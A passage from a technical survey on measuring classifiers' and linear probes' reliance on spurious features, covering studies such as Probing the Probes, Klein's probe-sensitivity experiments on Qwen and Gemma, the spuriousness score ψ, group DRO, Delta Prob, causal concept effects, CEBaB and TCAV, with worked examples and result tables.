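In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) looked for this problem in ResNet50, a trained image classifier. They studied concept activation vectors, which are the weights of a linear probe used as the direction that represents a concept. Their concepts were 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without.

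Each image produces far more activations than there were training images, and logistic regression separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts. Many different boundaries would have separated them equally well, so the details of training determined which one each probe learned, as in the lemma. The probes averaged 81% accuracy on new images.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers trained a second set using only images without the object. For horses, they collected 50 such images that the ordinary probe had wrongly classified as containing horses, then trained a new probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without horses. Averaged over all the concepts, the new probes detected the real object with 74% accuracy. The mean cosine similarity between the ordinary and new probes was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction. For comparison, the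 similarity between the ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear together, was 0.44.

The 74% score shows that a probe can do well without having seen an example of its concept. This is weaker than the conclusion Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues draw, that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. Because the ordinary probe selected the false alarms, a probe trained to recognize them will tend to copy the ordinary probe's direction, including any part that responds to horses. Some false alarms may also share real features with the object, as a cow shares four legs with a horse.

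In a more direct test, they replaced everything around the object with a random image that did not contain it, and did the same for images without the object. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Another type of probe, trained to match an outline of the object, scored only 63.3% on ordinary images but 59.0% with random backgrounds. Someone choosing by accuracy on ordinary images would have picked the probe that depended more on the background.

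Part of the fall in accuracy probably has another cause, because none of the ten types of probe, including those trained on outlines, scored above 60.7% with random backgrounds. The pasted images may be hard for ResNet50 to process, in which case even a probe that responded only to its concept would have lost accuracy.

### Equally accurate probes for language models

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) compares equally accurate probes and measures how much they differ in their response to something other than the target concept. It starts with an argument for why accuracy can't reveal this difference. Let T be 1 if a text has the target concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the same for another attribute, which Klein calls the nuisance. The argument compares a probe whose score is T with one whose score is T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1.

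The second probe is like head C in the earlier example, which used negation and still got every answer right. AUROC is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Both probes have a perfect AUROC because texts with the concept score at least 1 and texts without it score at most α, but only the second probe's score changes with the nuisance.

Klein trained probes on the internal states of two fairly small open language models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each setting had 70 probes, covering three standard linear methods at different strengths and seven depths in the model. In the main experiment, the concept and the nuisance agreed in 90% of the training texts (κ = 0.9).

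To measure sensitivity, Klein edited texts so that only the nuisance changed, for example by swapping the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in a biography. Sensitivity is the average change in the probe's score, divided by the average gap in score between texts with and without the concept. A value of 0 means no net change, and 1 means the edit moves the score as far as changing the concept would. The table covers only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

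| Texts | Concept | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First-person words | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

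The clearest case is the biographies, where 65 of the 70 probes for Qwen were equivalent to the best, which had an AUROC of 0.998. Changing the subject's gender moved the scores of some of these 65 probes by 9% of the gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores, and others by 42%. The restaurant probes were worse in absolute terms. For some, rewriting what a review said about the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite opinion.

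Choosing the most accurate probe would not reliably have avoided sensitivity to other features. The rank correlation between accuracy and this sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the settings and models. More accurate probes tended to be less sensitive in the restaurant reviews, but in the biographies the correlation was weakly positive, so more accurate probes were, if anything, more sensitive to gender.

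### The effect of the probe's training data

In the two Amazon settings, a correlation between a nuisance feature and the concept in the probe's own training data was enough to make the probe respond to the nuisance. In ordinary reviews, negation words appear in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. When Klein gave both nuisances the same correlation in training, the typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Negation should have had the larger effect if probes responded to a nuisance because of its natural link to the concept.

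Removing that correlation mostly removed the effect. At κ = 0.5, the sensitivity of the most accurate probes was within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both Amazon settings. The shifts were therefore probably not mainly due to the language model itself representing a man's biography as more like a surgeon's. Editing a text does change the model's internal state, but if the probes had mainly been detecting such a resemblance correctly, the shift should have remained after training on balanced data.

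Balanced data worked less well for the restaurant reviews. Sensitivity for Qwen still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28, and shifts in opposite directions partly canceled out in the average. Ignoring direction, the typical shift was 0.25, compared with 0.06 for edits that only replaced neutral words with synonyms, though those edits were also smaller. Klein attributes this to geometry, since the direction that separates good food from bad in the model's internal states has a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83 with the direction for service. These representations are far from the clean division into z_m and z_p that Kumar and colleagues assume, so a probe for one opinion will easily pick up the other.

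The quality of the edits limits the precision of these numbers. A language model wrote the edits to the biographies and Amazon reviews, and two language models judged whether each edit had changed only the nuisance. The judges often disagreed, and Klein kept only the edits that both accepted. People wrote the edits to the restaurant reviews, and 86 of those 210 edits were kept. Two other models read a sample of the accepted negation edits and rated 12% to 22% as broken or as having changed the opinion, its strength or a fact. The probes ranked much the same with and without the filter, so the differences between probes are more trustworthy than the exact values.

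Klein also tested comments labeled as toxic or not, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. The judges rejected most of the edits, but Klein found without relying on them that, at κ = 0.9, the most accurate probes usually ranked harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. These probes had an AUROC above 0.92 on data with the usual correlation, so a developer could easily have deployed one as a toxicity filter.

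### Choosing a better probe

Klein proposes a remedy that uses the minority groups, where the concept and the nuisance disagree. A researcher trains several probes and chooses the one that best ranks the minority examples in a separate development set. This requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts.

For Qwen on the biographies, the rule lowered sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.13 and reduced AUROC by 0.001. On the restaurant reviews, sensitivity fell from 0.69 to 0.54 and AUROC by 0.012. The rule made almost no difference for negation in the Amazon reviews, where the probe usually chosen was already insensitive. Klein then added probes trained after removing the average difference that the nuisance makes to the internal states. The rule selected one of these every time, and sensitivity fell to 0.03 for the biographies and 0.34 for the restaurant reviews.

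The rule protects only against a nuisance that someone has thought of and labeled, and Klein tested it only for linear probes. Accuracy on the minority groups also has to be read together with overall accuracy, because in those groups the concept is present exactly when the nuisance is absent. A probe that detected only the absence of the nuisance would rank every minority example correctly.

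## How is the spuriousness score defined and computed?

Klein's rule for choosing a probe relies on examples where the concept and a correlated feature disagree. Kumar and colleagues had earlier used such examples to test the main-task classifier. Their Definition 3.1 gives the spuriousness score ψ (psi) of a classifier f as

ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f(S_min) ÷ Acc*(S_min)|

Acc_f(S_min) is the share of minority-group examples that f classifies correctly. Acc*(S_min) is the same share for a clean classifier, which does not use the spurious concept. If the clean classifier's accuracy is 0.90 and the tested one's is 0.63, the ratio is 0.70 and ψ is 0.30, meaning the tested classifier's accuracy on the minority group is 30% lower than the clean classifier's.

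The score excludes S_maj because the task features and the concept predict the same label there, so a correct prediction could come from either. In S_min they predict opposite labels, so a classifier that relies on the concept can make errors. These errors have little effect on overall accuracy when S_min is small. At κ = 0.9, a drop in accuracy on S_min from 0.90 to 0.63 lowers overall accuracy by 2.7 points.

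The definition divides by the accuracy of a clean classifier because minority examples can also be hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) point out that groups in real data can differ in other ways, such as having more wrong labels, in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. If 10% of the labels in S_min are wrong, even a classifier that predicted every true label would have an accuracy of only 0.90 there.

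Suppose a classifier follows the concept on a random 30% of inputs and otherwise answers as the clean classifier would. Following the concept always gives the wrong answer in S_min, so the classifier's accuracy there is 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63, and ψ is 0.30. If the examples were harder and the clean classifier got only 0.60, the tested classifier would get 0.42. The gap between the two accuracies would shrink from 0.27 to 0.18, but ψ would still be 0.30 because the gap is divided by the clean classifier's accuracy. Real classifiers weigh several features together instead of switching between two rules, so ψ is not literally the share of inputs on which they follow the concept.

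A score of 0 means that the classifier is as accurate on S_min as the clean one, and a score of 1 means that it gets all of S_min wrong. Because of the absolute value, a classifier that does better than the clean one also gets a positive score. If the clean classifier's accuracy is 0.90, accuracies of 0.81 and 0.99 both give a score of 0.10, so researchers should report the two accuracies along with ψ.

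κ describes the data and ψ describes the classifier. *UNMASK* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the attributes that correlate with the label in the training data and the subset of them that the trained model relies on. A high κ need not produce a high ψ. On Kumar and colleagues' artificial text without label noise, ordinary training gave a score of 0 whatever the value of κ.

### From worst-group accuracy to ψ

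Kumar and colleagues got the idea of measuring accuracy on minority groups from Sagawa and colleagues, who group examples by label and spurious attribute and report the lowest accuracy in any group, called worst-group accuracy. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, describes this as the most common measure of robustness to them. The survey also lists "bias-conflicting accuracy", which typically covers the minority groups, so it is close to Acc_f(S_min).

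Sagawa and colleagues also used the groups in training. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. On its own, group DRO often made little difference, because a large network can fit every training example in every group. It worked much better with strong regularization or early stopping.

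The table shows worst-group test accuracy for ordinary training and for group DRO with early stopping. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. The last column gives ψ, computed from these accuracies with the group DRO classifier as the reference.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO, early stopping | Relative shortfall |
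|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 86.0% | 0.30 |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 88.3% | 0.53 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 77.7% | 0.15 |

The ordinary Waterbirds and MultiNLI classifiers have similarly low worst-group accuracy, but the relative shortfall is twice as large for Waterbirds because group DRO raised accuracy much less on MultiNLI. Much of the error on MultiNLI may come from the difficulty of the task. The last column only illustrates what a reference adds, since a group DRO classifier isn't necessarily clean and the worst group is not the same as S_min.

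*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) distinguishes the worst group, which depends on the method under test, from the minority group, which depends only on the data. In that paper, the minority group is the single group with the fewest training examples. The two groups are usually the same, but not always. A fixed set of examples suits a ratio like ψ because both accuracies then refer to the same examples.

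However, S_min combines two groups, and the larger one can hide poor accuracy in the smaller one. In the MultiNLI training set described earlier, contradictions without a negation word make up 94% of S_min. A classifier that got 90% of those right, but only 20% of the non-contradictions with a negation word, would still get 86% of S_min right, despite a worst-group accuracy of 20%. Checking the two minority groups separately, or testing on equal numbers from each, would make this problem easier to see.

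### Computing the score

The calculation has five steps.

1. Label each example for the main task (y_m) and the concept (y_p).
2. Sort the examples into the four groups and take the two that make up S_min.
3. Train a reference classifier of the same kind as the tested one, using only examples with one fixed value of the concept.
4. Run both classifiers on the same examples from S_min, which neither has seen in training, and record their accuracies.
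5. Divide the tested classifier's accuracy by the reference's, subtract the result from 1 and drop any minus sign.

The examples in step 4 must be new because large networks can memorize the exceptions to a correlation. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary Waterbirds classifier got 100% of its training images right, but only 60% of the test images in its worst group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also reports that models often had perfect training accuracy on minority groups but poor test accuracy on them. Computing ψ on the training data would have given a score close to 0.

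There must also be enough minority examples. Kumar and colleagues draw 10,000 examples from each real dataset and keep 20% for testing. If a tenth of those 2,000 test examples are in S_min, each accuracy is computed from 200 examples. For the case with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.63, the standard error of ψ is then about 0.04, assuming that the two classifiers make their mistakes independently. With 20 minority examples, it would be about 0.13. Kumar and colleagues repeat each experiment with three random seeds, since two training runs on the same data can produce different classifiers.

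The reference classifier in step 3 should not rely on the concept, because the concept does not vary in its training data, just as tense did not vary in the data for Ravichander and colleagues' all-past classifiers. For MultiNLI, Kumar and colleagues use a reference trained without negation words. They also use two collections of tweets. For the first, where the task is to detect whether a tweet mentions another user and the concept is the author's gender, they train the reference only on tweets by women. For the second, where the task is to predict sentiment and the concept is the author's race, they train it only on tweets labeled as written by non-Hispanic white authors.

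A dataset with only one concept value can't be divided into majority and minority groups, because the concept can't correlate with the label. The MultiNLI reference data, for example, contain no non-contradictions with a negation word. The examples for step 4 therefore have to come from other data in which the concept varies, and some of them will contain words such as "never" that were absent from the data used to train the reference on the task.

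Kumar and colleagues met this problem when they wanted to track a clean classifier's score during training. For that experiment, they trained it on data with κ = 0.5, for both the artificial text and MultiNLI. The concept then varies but has no overall correlation with the label, so the groups exist and a classifier gains little by using the concept. This doesn't guarantee a clean classifier, because the positions of the examples can still tilt its decision boundary towards the concept, as in the four-point example above.

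### The score for the three heads

The three heads described earlier show how ψ differs from probe accuracy. Head A uses only the task feature z_m and ignores the negation feature z_p, so it can serve as the clean classifier, and Acc*(S_min) is 1. The table assumes κ = 0.9.

| Head | Total | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on S_min | ψ | Accuracy of a negation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | z_m | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
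| B | z_m + 2 z_p | 90% | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| C | z_m + 0.5 z_p | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The probe's accuracy is the same for all three heads, but ψ separates A from B as clearly as possible. ψ doesn't separate A from C, because C's use of negation never reverses an answer on these inputs. Kumar and colleagues' other measure, Delta Prob, would separate them, because changing the concept changes the probability that C assigns to a contradiction.

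### A version for probes

Kumar and colleagues also define a score for probes (Definition E.1), using the same formula but swapping the roles of the task and the concept. Accuracy is now measured on predicting y_p, and the reference is a clean probe that doesn't use the main-task features. They train this probe on examples with a single value of y_m, such as contradictions only, so that the main-task label gives no information about negation. S_min stays the same because it contains the examples where the two labels disagree.

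In the earlier case, the representation contains nothing about negation, so the probe copies the main-task answer. That answer is wrong for every example in S_min, so the probe's accuracy there is 0. A clean probe can only guess, so it gets about half of S_min right, and the copying probe's spuriousness score is |1 − 0 ÷ 0.5| = 1. At κ = 0.5, the probe has nothing useful to copy, so it guesses as the clean probe does, and its spuriousness score is about 0.

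The main-task classifier in this example has a score of 0 throughout, because its representation contains no information about negation that it could use. A high score for a probe is therefore a reason to distrust the probe, not evidence that the main classifier uses the concept.

### Another measure called a spuriousness score

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, use "spuriousness score" for a different quantity. They work with images for which nobody has labeled the spurious concepts, so they have to search for candidates. A vision-language model writes a short description of each training image, and a program extracts the nouns and adjectives, such as "pond" or "sandy", as possible spurious attributes.

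For each class c and attribute a, the score is

γ(c, a) = tanh(|log(accuracy with a ÷ accuracy without a)|)

Both accuracies are for the same classifier on training images of class c. Tanh leaves small positive numbers almost unchanged and compresses large ones to below 1. If a classifier recognizes 90% of waterbirds in images with a pond and 60% in images without one, the ratio is 1.5, its natural logarithm is 0.405 and the score is 0.385.

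*Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (2024), by the same researchers, uses the same formula and explains its form. Division separates the attributes more than subtracting the accuracies would, the logarithm avoids extreme values, and tanh keeps the score between 0 and 1. With a natural logarithm, the formula simplifies to |p² − q²| ÷ (p² + q²), where p and q are the two accuracies. This is never smaller than the difference between them, so the advantage of division over subtraction remains after the logarithm and tanh are applied. The exact form may not matter much, since the paper reports that its training method works about as well with other choices.

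The score is defined as 0 if every image of the class has the attribute, because the attribute may then be part of the object itself. It is also 0 if no image has the attribute, because the attribute then can't correlate with the class.

The score uses an absolute value so that concepts that lower accuracy can also score high. Among Waterbirds images of landbirds, "pool" had the highest score because a pool makes the classifier more likely to answer "waterbird", which lowers its accuracy. The rest of the top ten for landbirds included "boat", "pond", "beach" and "water". The list for waterbirds included "forest", "tree" and "branch", but also "front", "middle" and "photo", which have no obvious connection with land or water.

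Zheng and colleagues used the scores to group images and retrain the classifier, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 66.4% to 87.3% without any labels for the background. This gain is only modest evidence for the score itself, because they found that balanced sampling was the most important part of the method. Replacing the scores with a simple record of which attributes each image had did lower accuracy.

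The main difference is that ψ compares two classifiers on the same examples, while γ compares one classifier's accuracy on two sets of examples. Suppose a clean classifier recognizes 95% of contradictions with a negation word and 80% of those without, only because the second kind is harder. Its ψ is 0, since it is compared with itself, but its γ for negation is 0.17.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023), which ranks attributes by a similar gap in accuracy, warns that the gap can also appear for legitimate attributes. For example, a classifier may recognize yellow taxis better than other taxis, but yellow is a reasonable clue to a taxi. γ has the same limitation, since it can be high for any attribute that makes a class easier or harder to recognize. A person who computes ψ, by contrast, has to decide beforehand that the concept is spurious.

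Zheng and colleagues also compute γ on the training data, so a classifier that has memorized its training images will get low scores for every attribute. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary Waterbirds classifier, for example, was right on essentially all its training images, so its γ would be near 0 for almost every attribute.

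## How can sensitivity be measured by changing the concept itself?

ψ counts wrong answers, so head C gets a score of 0 even though negation changes its output. A more direct test applies the definition of use: change the concept in an input, leave the rest alone and compare the classifier's outputs. Since clean changes of this kind are hard to make, researchers also use pasted marks, generated images, human rewriting and gradients, each with its own errors.

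### Making a sentence longer without changing its answer

Kumar and colleagues call their version Delta Prob. They describe it in words, which amount to this formula:

Delta Prob = average of |p(x) − p(x′)|

Here x is a test input, x′ is the same input with the concept changed, and p is the probability that the classifier gives to a main-task label, such as "contradiction".

Kumar and colleagues measure sensitivity this way only for their artificial text, where they know exactly which words to change. Each artificial sentence starts as ten random words, drawn either from a list of number words or from a list of other words, such as "dog", "river" and "pencil". The main task is to detect number words. They make a sentence long by adding the word "pad" ten times, and they do this mostly to sentences with number words so that length correlates with the main task's label.

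Changing the concept then means adding or deleting the ten pads. This can't affect whether the sentence contains a number word, so the correct answer stays the same. The edited sentence resembles others in the data as long as κ is below 1, since the minority groups contain long sentences without number words and short ones with them. Because the encoder adds up fixed embeddings, the pads shift every sentence's encoding by the same amount. The edit can't show whether a classifier has learned to recognize length or "pad", because every long sentence contains the pads.

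Computing Delta Prob for the three heads requires turning each total t into a probability with the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t)). For a contradiction with a negation word, head C's total is 1.5 and its probability is 0.818. Removing the negation lowers the total to 0.5 and the probability to 0.622, a change of about 0.20. The change is the same size for non-contradictions, so C's Delta Prob is about 0.20. Head A's is 0 and head B's is 0.68, so the measure distinguishes all three heads.

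Delta Prob also depends on the classifier's confidence. If all of C's weights were ten times larger, it would make the same predictions and rely on negation in the same proportion. But the totals for a contradiction would be 15 and 5, both probabilities would exceed 0.99, and Delta Prob would fall below 0.01. A low Delta Prob for a very confident classifier is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't use the concept, at least on easy inputs. Kumar and colleagues treat Delta Prob as the ideal measure and use it to check ψ, which largely agrees with it on their artificial text.

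### Adding a hospital tag to an X-ray

In images, it is often easy to add a mark. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used this to define a "spurious score":

spurious score = P(f(x with the signal) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j)

The signal is the added mark, j is the class the mark accompanied in training, and x is an image without the mark. If a classifier puts 100 unmarked images in classes other than j, and adding the mark moves 90 of them into j, the score is 0.9.

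The score doesn't require a clean classifier for comparison, but like ψ, it detects only changed answers. If negation is the signal and contradiction is class j, head B scores 1 and head C scores 0.

Adebayo and colleagues used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. Their signals were a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. They trained classifiers on data in which only one class had the signal, for example by pasting the tag "MGH" onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They called a classifier "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

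These thresholds create clear test cases and don't define what is acceptable. A classifier with a score of 0.5 would count as neither spurious nor normal in this study, but a tag would change half its answers, and few hospitals would want that.

Adebayo and colleagues knew which classifiers relied on a signal, so they could test whether common explanation methods would reveal it. Feature attribution methods produce a map of the pixels that supposedly mattered most. For images that all had the tag, the table shows how closely these maps matched an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical.

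| Attribution method | Hands, spurious classifier | Hands, normal classifier | Dogs, spurious classifier | Dogs, normal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the classifier relied on it. For dogs, the input gradient matched the ideal map better with the normal classifier than with the spurious one. A person could therefore learn little from a highlighted tag about whether the classifier used it. All four methods also did poorly at revealing reliance on the blur.

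TCAV, which tests a concept chosen by the user, did better. It detected the tag and the stripes and raised fewer false alarms, but it missed the blur. Adebayo and colleagues also tried ranking the training images by their influence on a prediction. With a spurious classifier, more tagged images ranked near the top, but the user had to start from a tagged test image to see this.

The methods did worse when the user didn't know what to look for. Such a user would probably examine images without the tag, or test only medical concepts such as the bones of the wrist. A statistical test could not distinguish the spurious classifiers' scores for those concepts from the normal classifiers' scores.

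The evidence on attribution maps is less clear. For untagged hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave maps with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 between spurious and normal classifiers, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb. So the maps did differ, but a hospital with only one classifier would have nothing to compare its maps with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations of spurious and normal classifiers, and argues that some methods may detect unknown signals after all.

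Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without explanations, the median rating for a spurious classifier was 4. Among people who had no warning about possible signals, each kind of explanation lowered the median to 3. The median fell to 2 only among people who had the warning and used TCAV. With training-image rankings, the median for normal classifiers was also 3, so the rankings made people more cautious without helping them tell the classifiers apart.

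The spurious score doesn't solve this problem either, because somebody has to suspect a hospital tag before pasting one onto an X-ray.

### The average effect of a concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a more general measure:

causal concept effect = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

E is an average, and f(x) is the classifier's output, such as the probability of a class. The notation do(C = 1), which comes from research on causation, means setting the concept to "present" and leaving everything else unchanged, rather than selecting inputs that already have the concept. Head C's effect for negation on the contradiction probability is +0.20.

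The sign of the causal concept effect shows the effect's direction, but it lets opposite effects cancel out. If negation raised the probability of a contradiction by 0.3 for half the inputs and lowered it by 0.3 for the rest, the causal concept effect would be 0, while Delta Prob, which uses absolute values, would be 0.3.

To show why selecting inputs is not enough, Goyal and colleagues drew images of a single bar that was horizontal or vertical and red or green. The task was to recognize the bar's orientation. They could change a bar's color while keeping its position and width the same, which let them calculate the true effect of color exactly. They also pasted an object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers so that they could add or remove it.

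| Images | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | Difference between selected images | TCAV | Estimate from generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

In the first row, the classifier ignored color. But 60% of the red bars are horizontal and only 40% of the green ones, so even a perfect classifier should answer "horizontal" more often for red bars, by about 0.20. Goyal and colleagues measured a difference of 0.21. The TCAV score was 0.76, but it is on a different scale, so it can only be meaningfully compared with zero.

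The last column comes from a method for images that nobody can edit directly. Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images, to produce images with a requested label and concept. They generated pairs that shared everything except the concept and averaged the difference in the classifier's outputs. These estimates were close to the true effects. A variant that started from a real image and regenerated it with the concept changed was less accurate, giving 0.30 and 0.35 for the two strongly correlated datasets, about half the true effects.

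The generator can also learn the correlation it is supposed to break. If cars and bicycles often appear together in its training images, it may add a car whenever someone requests a bicycle, and the measured effect of bicycles would then include the effect of cars. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. The main-task label should have a large effect on the output, and a random dummy concept should have almost none. On images of colored digits, the estimated effect of a dummy concept was 0.003. An estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong, but failing them suggests that it is badly wrong.

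### Restaurant reviews edited by people

People can also write the changed inputs. *CEBaB* (2022), by Abraham and colleagues, introduces a collection of restaurant reviews for measuring causal concept effects. The collection began with 2,299 real reviews from the booking site OpenTable, according to *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022). Writers edited these reviews following instructions such as "change the food evaluation from negative to positive", which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five crowd workers rated each text from one to five stars. The concepts are the reviewer's opinions of the food, service, ambiance and noise, each labeled positive, negative or unknown.

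In one pair, the original text is "The food was average, but the service was terrible," and the edited version changes "average" to "above average". A researcher can run both versions through a sentiment classifier and treat the difference in its outputs as the effect of changing the opinion of the food. These edits test the main classifier, whereas Klein's edited texts, discussed earlier, tested the sensitivity of probes.

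Better food should improve a review, so the change in human ratings is a more suitable standard here than zero effect. The original received ratings of 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the edited version received 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2, so the average rose by 0.4 stars. A classifier whose predicted rating rose by two stars would be giving the food too much weight.

Human edits isolate a concept only approximately. Another pair in the paper is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", both written to change the ambiance. Replacing "hated" with "loved" reverses the opinion of the whole visit, so a large change in output wouldn't show that the classifier was sensitive to ambiance in particular.

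Edits also take a lot of work. *MCCE* (2024) describes CEBaB as the only dataset its authors knew of with human-verified text of this kind. *Causal Proxy Models* also tries an easier substitute, a different real review with the desired combination of opinions. But two real reviews differ in many other ways, so this partly returns to comparing selected inputs.

*UNMASK* instead reduces the number of concepts that need edits. It first checks the minority group in which a cue is present, such as non-contradictions with a negation word. It generates edited texts only if the classifier predicts the label associated with the cue significantly more often for these examples than when the cue is absent. However, this screening would exclude negation for head C, because head C answers all such examples correctly.

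### A concept direction that comes from a probe

Gradient-based methods change the representation instead of the input, so they don't need edited text or images. The best known is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To test whether a zebra classifier is sensitive to stripes, a researcher trains a linear probe on one layer's activations to separate images of striped objects from random images. The probe's weights are the concept activation vector, v.

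The sensitivity of class k to the concept, for an input with activations z, is

sensitivity = ∇h_k(z) · v

where h_k is the network's total for class k and ∇h_k is its gradient, which gives the rate at which the total changes with each activation. The product is positive if a tiny step along v would raise the total. The TCAV score is the share of the inputs in class k whose sensitivity is positive.

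Because v comes from a probe, the probe's errors carry over to the sensitivity. For example, suppose head A, whose total is z_m, is applied to the representation in the four-point example from Kumar and colleagues' lemma. Head A doesn't use the concept feature z_p, so its gradient is (1, 0) everywhere. With the clean probe's direction, (0, 1), the sensitivity is correctly 0. With the max-margin probe's direction, (0.447, 0.894), the sensitivity is 0.447 for every input, so the TCAV score is 100%.

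The score counts only the sign of the sensitivity, so a much smaller tilt would also give 100%. If training stopped after the first step, when the probe's weights lie along (−0.25, 2), every sensitivity would be negative and the score would be 0%. In all these cases, the head ignores the concept and the probe's accuracy is 100%.

Researchers usually train the probe many times (100 in Adebayo and colleagues' study) and keep only statistically significant results. This guards against directions that arise by chance, but not against a tilt that recurs in every run. Such a tilt may explain part of TCAV's score of 0.76 for the color that Goyal and colleagues' classifier ignored. The problem doesn't always appear, since TCAV raised few false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' study.

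*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) identifies another source of error. The ordinary concept vector uses the weights of a classifier trained to detect the concept. Those weights have to separate examples despite noise and other concepts, so they can point away from the direction in which the activations change when the concept appears. The paper instead proposes a pattern-based vector, which estimates that direction from how the activations vary with the concept label. In a two-dimensional toy experiment, the pattern-based vector matched the true direction exactly, while the ordinary concept vector did not.

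Correlated task features are also a problem for the pattern-based direction. For a concept that is either present or absent, this direction is given by the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. In the square example, at κ = 0.9, the difference lies along (0.8, 1), so it contains a large part of the task feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* partly solves this by computing the concept vector from examples of a single class. In the square, z_m is then constant and the direction becomes (0, 1).

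### Gradient steps on misclassified images

A more recent gradient method doesn't need concept labels. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for spurious concepts in a frozen image classifier by examining its mistakes. They take the images that the classifier assigns to a class, cut them into patches, and break the patches' activations down into a small number of recurring patterns (ten per class in most of their experiments). Each pattern is a candidate concept, and the patches that activate it most strongly show what it represents.

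For each misclassified image, the method then computes a gradient step that changes the activations, but not the classifier's weights, to make the correct answer more likely. Suppose the classifier mistakes a waterbird for a landbird because the bird is in a forest. The bird's features are already present, so the step should mainly add the water concept. If the classifier mistakes a landbird on a beach for a waterbird, the step should remove the water concept.

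The bias score of a concept is the average of two numbers:

- among missed members of the class, the share where the step switches the concept on, minus the share where it switches it off
- among false members of the class, the share where the step switches the concept off, minus the share where it switches it on

If the step adds water to 14 of 20 missed waterbirds and removes it from 6 of 10 false waterbirds, with no changes in the other direction, the score is (0.7 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.65.

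On Waterbirds, concepts that scored above 0.55 were reliably about the background, which made up over 80% of their most typical patches on average. Vitry and colleagues used this threshold for the rest of the study. Suppressing the concepts above it raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% and overall accuracy from 82.1% to 86.4%. This supports the score, since suppressing concepts the classifier didn't use would have made little difference.

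The results on CelebA, where gender is the known spurious attribute, were more ambiguous. Suppression raised worst-group accuracy by up to 10.4 points, but the suppressed concepts were only weakly correlated with gender, at 0.16 on average compared with 0.12 for other concepts. The method may have found different spurious features, or gender may be too complex for a pattern found in small patches to capture.

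Mistakes can also have other causes. If a classifier misses waterbirds because reeds hide them, the gradient step may add features of the bird itself, which would give a legitimate concept a high score. The method also relies on mistakes, so it could not be applied to a classifier like head C, which makes none on the four kinds of input.

### Removing patches from an image

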